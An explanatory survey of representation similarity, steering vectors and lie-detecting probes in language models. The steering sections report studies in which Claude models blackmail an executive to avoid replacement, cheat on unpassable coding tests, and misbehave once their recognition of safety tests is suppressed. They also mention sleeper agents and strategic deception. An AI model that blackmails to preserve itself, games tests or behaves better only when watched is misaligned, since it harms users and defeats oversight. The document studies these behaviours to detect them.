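Large activations dominate CKA, so a few unusual inputs can determine the score. Suppose one neuron in each network responds to five inputs, with (1, −1, 1, −1, 0) in the first network and (1, 1, −1, −1, 0) in the second. CKA is 0. If the fifth value becomes 10 in both, CKA rises to 0.91, although the other four responses are unchanged. An outlier can also hide a similarity. If both networks respond with (1, −1, 1, −1, 0) and the fifth value becomes 10 in only one of them, CKA falls from 1 to 0.05. In real networks, researchers can raise or lower CKA in similar ways without significantly changing what the networks do.

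Extreme activation values also affect comparisons between language models and vision models. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger BLOOMZ language models are more similar to vision models. At the middle layers, the rank correlation between model size and CKA was 0.70 when they clipped extreme values first. Without clipping, it was −1.00, so the larger models appeared less similar to vision models.

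Another problem is that CKA tends to be positive even when two representations have nothing to do with each other. If a researcher randomly re-pairs the inputs of the two networks, the average CKA is

√(d₁ d₂) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of inputs, and d₁ and d₂ are the networks' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions along which their activations vary. With 1,001 inputs and an effective dimension of 500 in both networks, chance alone gives a CKA of 0.5. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that width also inflates CKA when two networks really do share information. In their model, CKA approaches 1 as width grows with a fixed number of inputs, whatever the true similarity.

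Chance similarity may therefore explain part of the finding that wider networks are more alike. It probably does not explain all of it, because chance alone would make networks most similar to the widest one, and Kornblith and colleagues' networks were generally more similar to others of the same width.

### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can work with another's activations. The researcher runs the first few layers of network f, passes the result through a small trainable layer h, and feeds it into the remaining layers of network g:

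stitched output = g(late)(h(f(early)(input)))

Usually h is an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). If the combined network performs well when only h is trained, the two representations are compatible up to such a map.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, review the main results. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) stitched a network trained to recognize objects to one trained to recognize places with little loss of performance, and found that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that networks trained without labels align closely with networks trained on labels. Merullo and colleagues (2022) connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map, and the combined model could caption images and answer questions about them.

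Unlike CKA, stitching measures an effect on the output. It has the same weakness as the flexible alignment maps in the previous section, since a powerful enough stitching layer could solve part of the task itself. Even with an affine layer, success shows only that g's later layers can use information from f, and the two networks may use it differently.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

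Huh and colleagues proposed that networks with different training data and objectives, including vision and language models, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real objects. In the analogy, images and texts are the shadows.

The main evidence uses a measure called mutual nearest neighbors. For each input, the researcher finds its k nearest neighbors in each of two networks and calculates the share that appears in both lists. Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on a wide range of vision tasks were more similar to one another than weaker models were.

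They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, giving the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models, with k set to 10. Better language models were more similar to the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16. At that score, the two models shared an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbors, while random lists would share about 0.1 neighbors. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or major differences.

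They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks prefer simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealized world. There, each event produces exactly one image and one caption, and a network learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. For suitable training methods and enough data, the dot product between two observations a and b becomes

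f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

If two events each occur in 10% of time windows and both occur in 4%, they coincide four times as often as they would by chance, and the natural logarithm of this ratio is 1.39. Images and captions of the same events have the same frequencies, so a network trained on the images and one trained on the captions learn the same dot products.

Real images and captions correspond less exactly. Huh and colleagues note that no picture can easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that more detailed captions increased the similarity, which supports the idea that missing information limits similarity.

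Some critics object to the hypothesis. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that representations cannot converge to the statistical model in question because that model is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may learn a shared statistical structure but rejects the inference from this to a single underlying reality. These objections do not challenge the measurements, but if they are right, the hypothesis amounts only to the claim that different models learn similar statistics from related data.

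### Is the similarity real, and how detailed is it?

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with a correction for chance. They shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and recalculated the score, which gave a threshold τ that random pairings exceed only 5% of the time. The corrected score is

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10 and a large one scores 0.45 with a threshold of 0.30. Their corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.21, so the apparent benefit of size disappears.

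Depth causes a similar problem. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so the highest score rises by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore recalculated the highest score after every shuffle. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA but stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbors. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

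Shi and colleagues argue that the correction may have removed the CKA trend. The threshold for a maximum over layers tends to depend on the layers with the highest chance similarity, which may not be the layers with the highest real score. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the size trend from 0.68 to −0.85, while in the Pythia family the trend barely changed (0.93 to 0.89). When they compared only the middle layers or only the last layers, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families they tested.

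Their explanation is incomplete, because correcting each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which they had not expected. That family included only three model sizes. The results still show that the lack of a trend in CKA is weak evidence against convergence in overall geometry.

The nearest-neighbor result is limited instead by its small set of 1,024 images. The ten nearest neighbors are the closest 1% of that set, and many of them may be only loosely related to the original image. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) added millions of candidates, and the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. For a photograph of a car, the vision model might retrieve a car in the same pose from the larger set, while the language model might retrieve a caption about the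 same make of car.

Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger sets, so a larger set does not always make the score fall sharply. When Koepke and colleagues increased k in proportion to the set, so that it always covered the closest 1%, the score between vision and language models stayed stable. Shi and colleagues likewise attribute at least part of the drop to the finer scale of the comparison. Vision and language models therefore agree on broad categories but much less on fine distinctions.

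Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models were less similar to the vision model than the original trend predicted. The trend partly held on two tests of more basic language ability.

The size of the remaining gap between vision and language models depends on the measure used. With long, detailed captions, their similarity was 83% to 92% of that between vision models under CKA, but only 51% to 58% under RSA. Three directions carried 80% of CKA's weight, which explains why CKA mostly reflects coarse structure. Lengthening captions beyond 100 to 250 words increased similarity little, so missing detail in the text cannot account for the whole gap.

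### Similarity scores and behavior

A high similarity score does not guarantee similar behavior, because a concept can control the output even if it accounts for little of the variation in activations. Suppose two networks share ten directions that each have a variance of 1. Each network also has an eleventh direction with a variance of 0.1, and these two directions are unrelated. Their CKA is 10 / 10.01, or about 0.999, but if the output depends on the eleventh direction, the networks may still disagree on a large share of inputs.

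The score also depends on the inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) emphasizes that a representation is the product of a model and the data it receives. A sleeper agent and a harmless model might have nearly identical activations on ordinary text, so comparing them on inputs without the trigger would not reveal the difference.

Conversely, networks can behave alike despite low similarity. Koepke and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which networks with misaligned representations still functioned similarly. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), both SVCCA and CKA grouped recurrent networks by architecture, although the networks had all learned the same tasks.

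Similarity scores are most useful for choosing which layers to study. Researchers can use them to find redundant layers, match layers between models before comparing probes, or see which layers changed most during further training. The scores don't show which concept changed or whether the change affects the output.

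## How does representation engineering work from the top down?

Representation engineering starts from a concept such as honesty, finds a direction for it in a network's activations, and uses that direction to monitor and steer the network. Zou, Phan and colleagues named the approach in *Representation Engineering* (2023). They proposed a "cognitive science of AI" that studies what activations encode rather than how individual neurons compute it.

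### Two views of the brain

The idea comes from a debate in neuroscience about how to explain thought. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains thinking by how specific neurons transform signals and pass them along specific connections, as Sherrington did for reflexes. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it by the activity of whole populations of neurons. In this view, the activity of a thousand neurons at one moment is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and thinking is movement through such spaces or transformation from one to another.

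Experiments on decision-making in monkeys show the difference. A monkey watches a cloud of dots, most of them moving at random, and then moves its eyes to indicate which way the rest are drifting. On the Sherringtonian account, neurons in one visual area respond to motion in a particular direction and send signals to neurons in a second area, which add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold. But many neurons in the second area do not add up evidence individually, and the pattern appears only when researchers combine their activity. On the Hopfieldian account, the space of population activity has one axis for the strength of the motion and another for the choice, and the decision is a path through this space.

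Both sides agree that neurons and their connections produce the population activity, but they disagree about which description explains the behaviour. For a Hopfieldian, the wiring explains only the population activity.

Zou and colleagues place circuit analysis on the Sherringtonian side and their own approach on the Hopfieldian side. They liken purely bottom-up analysis to studying psychology through neurotransmitters, which is possible in principle but not necessarily useful. They also doubt that circuits could fully explain a neural network, because some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers. This argument is weak, since a circuit can contain backup components. Their practical argument was stronger in 2023, because finding a circuit took a lot of manual work, while finding a direction for honesty took a few dozen prompts.

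### From contrasting prompts to a reading vector

Zou and colleagues call their procedure linear artificial tomography, after the scans that neuroscientists use to record brain activity. The researcher first writes prompts that make the concept relevant. A prompt for studying truthfulness, for example, gives a question and an answer and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". In a test of whether the model could tell which of two situations was happier, accuracy was much lower without such a template.

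The setup is different for functions, Zou and colleagues' term for things the model does, such as lying. The researcher gives the model the same statement under two opposite instructions. One is "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest" with "a dishonest".

The researcher then records the model's activations. For a concept, the default is to record them at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would answer. For a function such as honesty, the researcher records them at every token of the response, because the model carries out the function throughout.

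Finally, the researcher subtracts the activations in each pair, scales every difference to length 1, and computes the first principal component, which is the direction along which the differences vary most. Zou and colleagues call this direction the reading vector, v. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough. The reading score of a new activation h is the dot product v·h, as in a linear probe.

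Suppose a layer produces two numbers, and the honest-minus-dishonest differences for four statements are (3, 1), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, −1). The first number reflects honesty and the second something irrelevant. Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average, here (3, 0), which leaves only variation in the irrelevant number. To prevent this, Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every other difference. The four differences become (−3, −1), (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (3, −1), and their average is zero. The variance is now 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so the reading vector is (1, 0). (All four differences have the same length, so scaling them would not change the result.)

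The mean-difference method would give the same direction with less effort, but the principal component also works on unlabelled pairs. For a concept like truthfulness, the researcher can pair answers at random without knowing which is more truthful, because a difference that points backward contributes to the same axis. The researcher still needs labels afterward to determine which end of the axis means "true" and to choose the layer. The disadvantage is that the method returns whatever varies most. Zou and colleagues report much lower accuracy in a small fraction of runs, when the few examples happened to differ in some superficial feature.

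### From reading to steering

The simplest way to steer is to add a multiple of the reading vector to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

With v = (1, 0), the activation (2, 5) has a score of 2. Steering with α = 4 gives (6, 5), and steering with α = −4 gives (−2, 5). Removing the component along v, as in concept erasure, gives (0, 5).

A reading vector shifts the activations in the same direction for every input. Zou and colleagues also tested contrast vectors, which depend on the input. They run the model on the same question under two opposite instructions, subtract one set of activations from the other, and add the difference during a third run. This takes more than three times the computation. Their third method avoids the extra runs by training small additional weight matrices (low-rank adapters) to move the activations to roughly where the contrast vector would have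 put them.

### The honesty experiments of 2023

Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if its statements are correct, and honest if they match its internal beliefs, so an honest model can be wrong.

Their main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The standard scoring method picks the multiple-choice answer that the model assigns the highest probability. Zou and colleagues compared this method with asking the model to rate how truthful each answer is, and with choosing the answer with the highest reading score. They computed the reading vector from three different small sets of examples. The table shows accuracy for three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat.

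| Model size (parameters) | Standard scoring | Asking for a rating | Reading vector (range over three example sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

Zou and colleagues concluded that the models often gave answers that contradicted their own internal concept of truth, and called this dishonesty. But asking the largest model for a rating closed about 29 points of a 40-point gap, so much of the gap may come from the scoring method rather than dishonesty. Standard scoring measures which answer is the most probable text, and a familiar misconception can be very probable.

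They next computed a vector for honesty from true statements under the two "pretend" instructions. It distinguished the instructions on new statements with more than 90% accuracy. To detect lies, they summed its scores across the middle 20 layers at each token. In one example, a student who got a D− has destroyed the teacher's gradebook and must report the grade. The detector responded when the model claimed a B+. It also responded to the words "say that I did better" in an answer that rejected lying and reported the D−, so the vector tracks the topic of lying as well as lying itself. These examples were selected, so they do not give an error rate.

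Steering provided the causal evidence. Subtracting the honesty vector made a model claim that the world's highest mountain is in the United States. The researchers then ran a larger test on TruthfulQA, again with standard scoring, using reading vectors and adapters obtained from an unrelated set of ordinary instructions. They compared several methods, including activation addition, an earlier technique that uses the difference between two prompts.

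| Method | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Activation addition | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Trained adapters | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

Instructing the model to be more truthful did not raise its score. The contrast vector raised it by 17 to 18 points, while the fixed reading vector raised it by only 3 to 7. A contrast vector contains the model's response to "be truthful" on the question being asked, so its success does not show that one direction controls honesty on all questions.

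The same team also tested behaviour over many steps, using text-based games that record how often a player acts immorally or gains power. They trained adapters to steer the 7-billion-parameter model away from both, which lowered its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0. Its game reward stayed almost the same (19.5 and 19.4). These effects are small, but they show that such steering can change actions as well as answers.

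### The best probe may be a poor steering vector

Zou and colleagues also compared how well a direction predicts a concept with how much it influences the model, using pairs of situations, one more pleasant than the other. They used five methods to find a direction and tested each result in three ways: how well it predicted the more pleasant situation, whether adding or subtracting it made the model continue a story more positively or negatively, and how much removing it reduced accuracy.

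Logistic regression predicted best, but steering with its direction had almost no effect. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" predicted and steered well, but removing it did little harm. The mean difference did best overall, and the principal component also did well on all three tests.

One possible reason for the logistic regression result is that a classifier also uses numbers that help it cancel noise. Suppose the first number in an activation is the concept plus three times a noise term, and the second number is the noise term alone. The direction (1, −3) cancels the noise and predicts the concept perfectly. Scaled to length 1, this direction is about (0.32, −0.95), so adding it to an activation mostly changes the second number, which is unrelated to the concept. The difference between the mean activations for high and low values of the concept lies entirely in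 the first number, as long as the noise has the same average in both groups.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, applied the top-down approach on a much larger scale. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from the company Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character experiences that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average over all emotions:

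v(emotion) = μ(emotion) − μ(all emotions)

They then removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, since these could reflect unrelated properties.

A vector made this way might detect only emotional words. To test for this, the researchers used prompts in which only a number changed. In one, a user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the score for "afraid" increased and the score for "calm" decreased.

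They also tested whether the vectors that predict the model's choices can change those choices. The model chose between pairs of 64 activities, such as formatting data or helping someone commit fraud. The researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. An activity's score on the "blissful" vector had a correlation of 0.71 with its rating, and its score on the "hostile" vector had a correlation of −0.74. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between how well a vector predicted preferences and how much it shifted them was 0.85. Prediction and steering therefore agreed much better than they did for the logistic regression direction above.

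The study also measured how steering affects misconduct. In one scenario, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that an early, unreleased version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does so. The table shows the rates after steering with a vector 5% as long as a typical residual stream activation.

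| Emotion vector | Subtracted | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 0% |

The researchers found the same pattern in seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when they subtracted the "desperate" vector at twice that strength, and about 70% of the time when they added it. Some of the cheating transcripts contained no sign of desperation, so a monitor that reads only the text could miss the vector's influence.

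The effects were often hard to predict from the emotion's name. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail. Adding a little "angry" increased it, but adding a lot led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which removed its leverage. Steering along one direction can also fix one problem and worsen another. Adding "calm" reduced both blackmail and cheating but made the model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Subtracting it reduced that tendency but made the model harsh.

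These vectors also respond to the emotions of any character in the text. The "desperate" vector scored high while the model read the executive's pleading emails, and again while it wrote its own reply, so a high score alone does not show whose emotion the model is representing. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that such representations produce, and they do not claim that the model feels anything.

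### Steering against evaluation awareness

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better in the test than in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's safety, describes 100 invented scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence against itself. The model did nothing wrong in any of them, but in more than 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

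Researchers at Anthropic chose 14 vectors that might represent this suspicion. Ten were features that a sparse autoencoder had learned, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". Each of the other four came from a single pair of prompts. For example, they subtracted the final activation for "The following is a real scenario" from the one for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from each vector at every token.

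All 14 interventions made the model mention tests less often. Several also led to misconduct, most of them in 1% to 5% of scenarios and the strongest in 8% to 9%. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% without steering. Ten randomly chosen autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the selected ones, caused a smaller drop in mentions of testing and no misconduct, so the strength of the disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the effects. The control is less convincing for the prompt-pair vectors, because the researchers did not scale those to the same length.

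The effect also depended on the test. Misconduct rose from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic concluded that recognizing tests accounts for only part of the model's good behaviour. It also considered two less interesting explanations. Steering may have impaired the model's reasoning, or the vectors may represent ethical conduct as well as suspicion of a test. Anthropic thought the second unlikely because the prompt pairs mention neither good nor bad behaviour.

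In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who heads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, uses this case to argue for simple methods. Nanda credits the success to subtracting activations on one pair of prompts and says that ambitious reverse engineering contributed nothing useful. The system card supports only part of this. The prompt-pair vectors worked, but so did autoencoder features. In a further experiment with longer conversations, the two vectors that stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour were the autoencoder feature for fake or suspicious content and the fictional-versus-real prompt pair. The main advantage of the simple method was therefore that its vectors were very easy to make.

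Nanda also reports that sparse autoencoders did worse than steering vectors and linear probes when his team already knew which concept it wanted to detect or change. The autoencoders were useful when the team did not yet know what to look for.

The same prompts may not work on another model. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* takes four steering strategies from Anthropic's reports and tries them on Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model. The paper reports that only the contrast between fiction and reality transferred, and that this vector linked awareness of the test with harmfulness. The second of Anthropic's "less interesting" explanations may therefore hold for some models even if not for Claude.

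Another difficulty is that nobody knows how a model would have behaved in deployment. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* avoids this problem by training a model to behave differently in the two settings. The training documents describe the model as adding type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. The researchers therefore know which behaviour steering should restore, and a steering vector did make the model act as if it were deployed. However, a habit that researchers deliberately train into a model may be easier to steer than one that arises by itself.

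### Does the model normally use the direction?

Like patching, steering does not show that the model normally relies on a direction, especially when it pushes activations far beyond their usual range. To study normal operation, researchers can check whether natural variation along the direction predicts variation in behaviour. Anthropic did this with an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, collecting ten responses to each of the 100 scenarios and measuring the activity of four autoencoder features related to evaluation awareness. Among responses that did not mention testing, the features predicted misconduct better than chance but only weakly. They predicted it even less well when measured on the scenario text alone. The features therefore seem to play a small part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

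The preference experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues passes a similar check, because emotions that predicted ratings without steering also changed those ratings when steered. The evidence on blackmail is less complete. The "desperate" score rises in unsteered transcripts as the model decides to blackmail, but such examples do not show how much of the 22% the score explains.

A direction can also be causal without capturing the whole concept. Since removing the "Love" minus "Hate" direction did little harm, the model must have had other information about how pleasant a situation was. The honesty vector, by contrast, includes more than honesty.

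### Why some steering vectors fail

Steering often works on average but fails on individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews earlier findings that the effect varies widely between inputs, sometimes goes in the wrong direction, and often does not carry over to differently worded prompts. Some behaviours hardly respond to steering, and high steering strengths make the text worse.

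Braun looked for properties of the training data that predict whether steering succeeds. He steered the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2-Chat with contrastive activation addition, which adds a mean-difference direction to the residual stream. He used 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

Agreement between the training examples was one useful predictor of reliable steering across the 36 datasets. Each pair of examples gives a difference vector, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Braun measured agreement as the cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector. Suppose the differences for one behaviour are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and those for another are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both averages point along (1, 0), but the cosine similarity is 0.95 for the first behaviour and only 0.32 for the second, where the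 average direction describes neither example well.

Steering was also more reliable when the positive and negative examples were further apart along the steering direction, relative to the spread within each group. Researchers can calculate both predictors from the training activations before steering the model.

Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. This fits his results, but low agreement could have other causes. The dataset might combine several behaviours under one label, or the model might not represent the behaviour clearly. Splitting the dataset might help if it combines several behaviours, while a nonlinear representation might require a more flexible steering method.

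Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well. A vector that steers well is therefore not necessarily the direction the model itself uses for the behaviour.

The vector for a trait can also depend on the character the model is playing. Researchers have extracted vectors for traits such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily) and evilness. Developers can use these vectors, often called persona vectors, to monitor or steer a model's character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* notes that researchers usually extract trait vectors while the model acts as a standard assistant. It repeats the extraction after prompting the model to adopt other personas. The vector for the same trait, such as assertiveness, changed with the persona, and these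 changes corresponded to differences in how well the vectors steered and how well probes worked. A vector from the standard assistant may therefore be least reliable when the model has moved away from that role, which is when a developer would most want to monitor it.

### Connections help predict which directions steer

Two directions can look alike but have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, gives an example. When a model answers a question about the color of grass, two of its active learned features respond to text about green and favor words related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "green" to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

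The features differed in which later features they promote or suppress. The feature that had no effect was connected mainly to features for color codes in programming, such as 00FF00. Suppressing it did change the answer when the question asked for the code for green. The feature that had an effect was connected to features for naming colors, including one that promotes the word "green". To rank these connections, the researchers multiplied the weight between two features by a measure of how often they are active together.

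They then tested whether this information helps in general. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model, to rank the candidates, and scored each ranking as

normalized rank = (position of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

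A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5. If the correct feature comes second out of four, the score is 1/3.

| Information about each feature | Average normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it favors | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, but with only those texts, the ranking was barely better than guessing. Downstream connections helped more than the list of favored words. However, even the best score is far from 0, and ten groups are a small sample.

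The researchers also repeated the blackmail scenario with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that normally recognizes the test and refuses. They examined several features related to desperation. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than describing it, and only that one made the model blackmail when they added it. This result qualifies the Hopfieldian claim that wiring is a secondary explanation. Researchers can find a direction for desperation without knowing the wiring, but knowing which later parts of the network respond to that direction helps them predict what it will do.

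## Can a probe tell when a language model is lying?

A probe can often detect that a model is lying if researchers instructed or pressured the model to lie about something it clearly knows. Results are mixed for models that learned in training to keep a secret, and nobody has a reliable set of deliberate, spontaneous lies to test probes on. A probe meant to detect lies may also respond to something else that usually accompanies them.

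### Four targets that are easy to confuse

Researchers might want to know whether a statement is true, whether the model believes it, whether the model is lying (stating something it believes to be false), or whether the text is about deception. The invented outputs in the table show how the answers can differ.

| Output | True? | Believed by the model? | A lie? | About deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
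| "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney", to please a user who insists on it | No | No | Yes | No |
| The name of a minister who resigned after the model's training ended | No | Yes | No | No |
| "Iago deceives Othello", in a summary of the play | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The first two rows differ in truth, belief and lying, so a probe trained only on such examples could be detecting any of the three. Zou and colleagues' honesty vector responded to an honest answer that mentioned a lie, so it did not separate lying from the topic of lying. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lie can also be true by accident. For example, if the model in the third row tried to give a wrong answer, it might name the minister's actual successor.

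Probes can also target strategic deception, which Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. This definition can include true but misleading statements, and it excludes the falsehoods a novelist writes without deceiving anyone.

### Searching for truth without labels

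People can label statements as true or false only when they know the answer, and those labels describe the world rather than the model's beliefs. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for a direction without using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

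For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes one text that ends with "Yes" and one that ends with "No", and records the model's activation for each. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. A linear probe then converts the two activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that each text is true. Training minimizes the average of

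loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from always outputting 0.5. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets of questions with two possible answers. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% over five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after a correction for bias toward one answer) and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. The loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "yes", so they used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

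They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompts with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. This suggests that CCS can recover knowledge that is missing from the output. However, starting with correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have confused the model without making it imitate the errors. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on lies, because they knew of no suitable test.

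### Why consistency does not identify knowledge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, suppose a probe answers every question by counting its letters, with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, where h is 1 if the count is even and 0 if it is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1, and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero.

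The theorem shows that such a probe exists, but it can be linear only if the activations encode the property in a suitable form. Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS learns in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and applied CCS to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews dropped to 50%, no better than guessing. Many CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Principal component analysis and clustering, two other methods that need no labels, also picked out the added word instead of the sentiment.

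In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A third version described only Alice's general position. The CCS probes trained on it differed only in their random starting weights, and almost half of them learned to predict her opinion on texts about companies.

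CCS thus seems to find whatever differs most prominently between the paired texts once the researcher has removed the effect of "Yes" and "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also argues that the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge. Burns and colleagues got 70.1% accuracy, almost as high as with CCS, by taking just the first principal component of the differences. The Alice experiments reveal a harder problem, because a model that predicts text must represent what other people think. A character's beliefs are as consistent as the model's own, so consistency alone cannot distinguish them.

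### Truth directions and the word "not"

Training a probe with labels avoids some of these problems, but the probe can still learn the wrong property. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed that an earlier probe for truth failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded to this objection in *The Geometry of Truth*, using simple statements about cities, translations and numbers, along with negated versions.

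Marks and Tegmark first located where Meta's LLaMA-2 13B stores a statement's truth. They ran the model on "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same sentence about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement made the model more likely to call it true. In the activations at the full stop, true and false statements about cities formed separate groups, but the direction that separated them was almost perpendicular to the direction that separated true and false negated statements.

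Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations encode both truth and how closely two things are associated. In the simplified example below, each activation has two numbers, one for each property.

| Statement | Activation (truth, association) | Score along (1, 1) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
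| Paris is not in France | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

The mean difference for the first two statements points along (1, 1), which gives both negated statements a score of 0. The mean difference for all four points along (1, 0) and classifies every statement correctly. Training on statements together with their negations can therefore remove the error. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues proposed a related fix that models truth with two directions, one that works for all statements and one that reverses for negated statements. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests a probe of this type, Truth2D, among other deception detectors.

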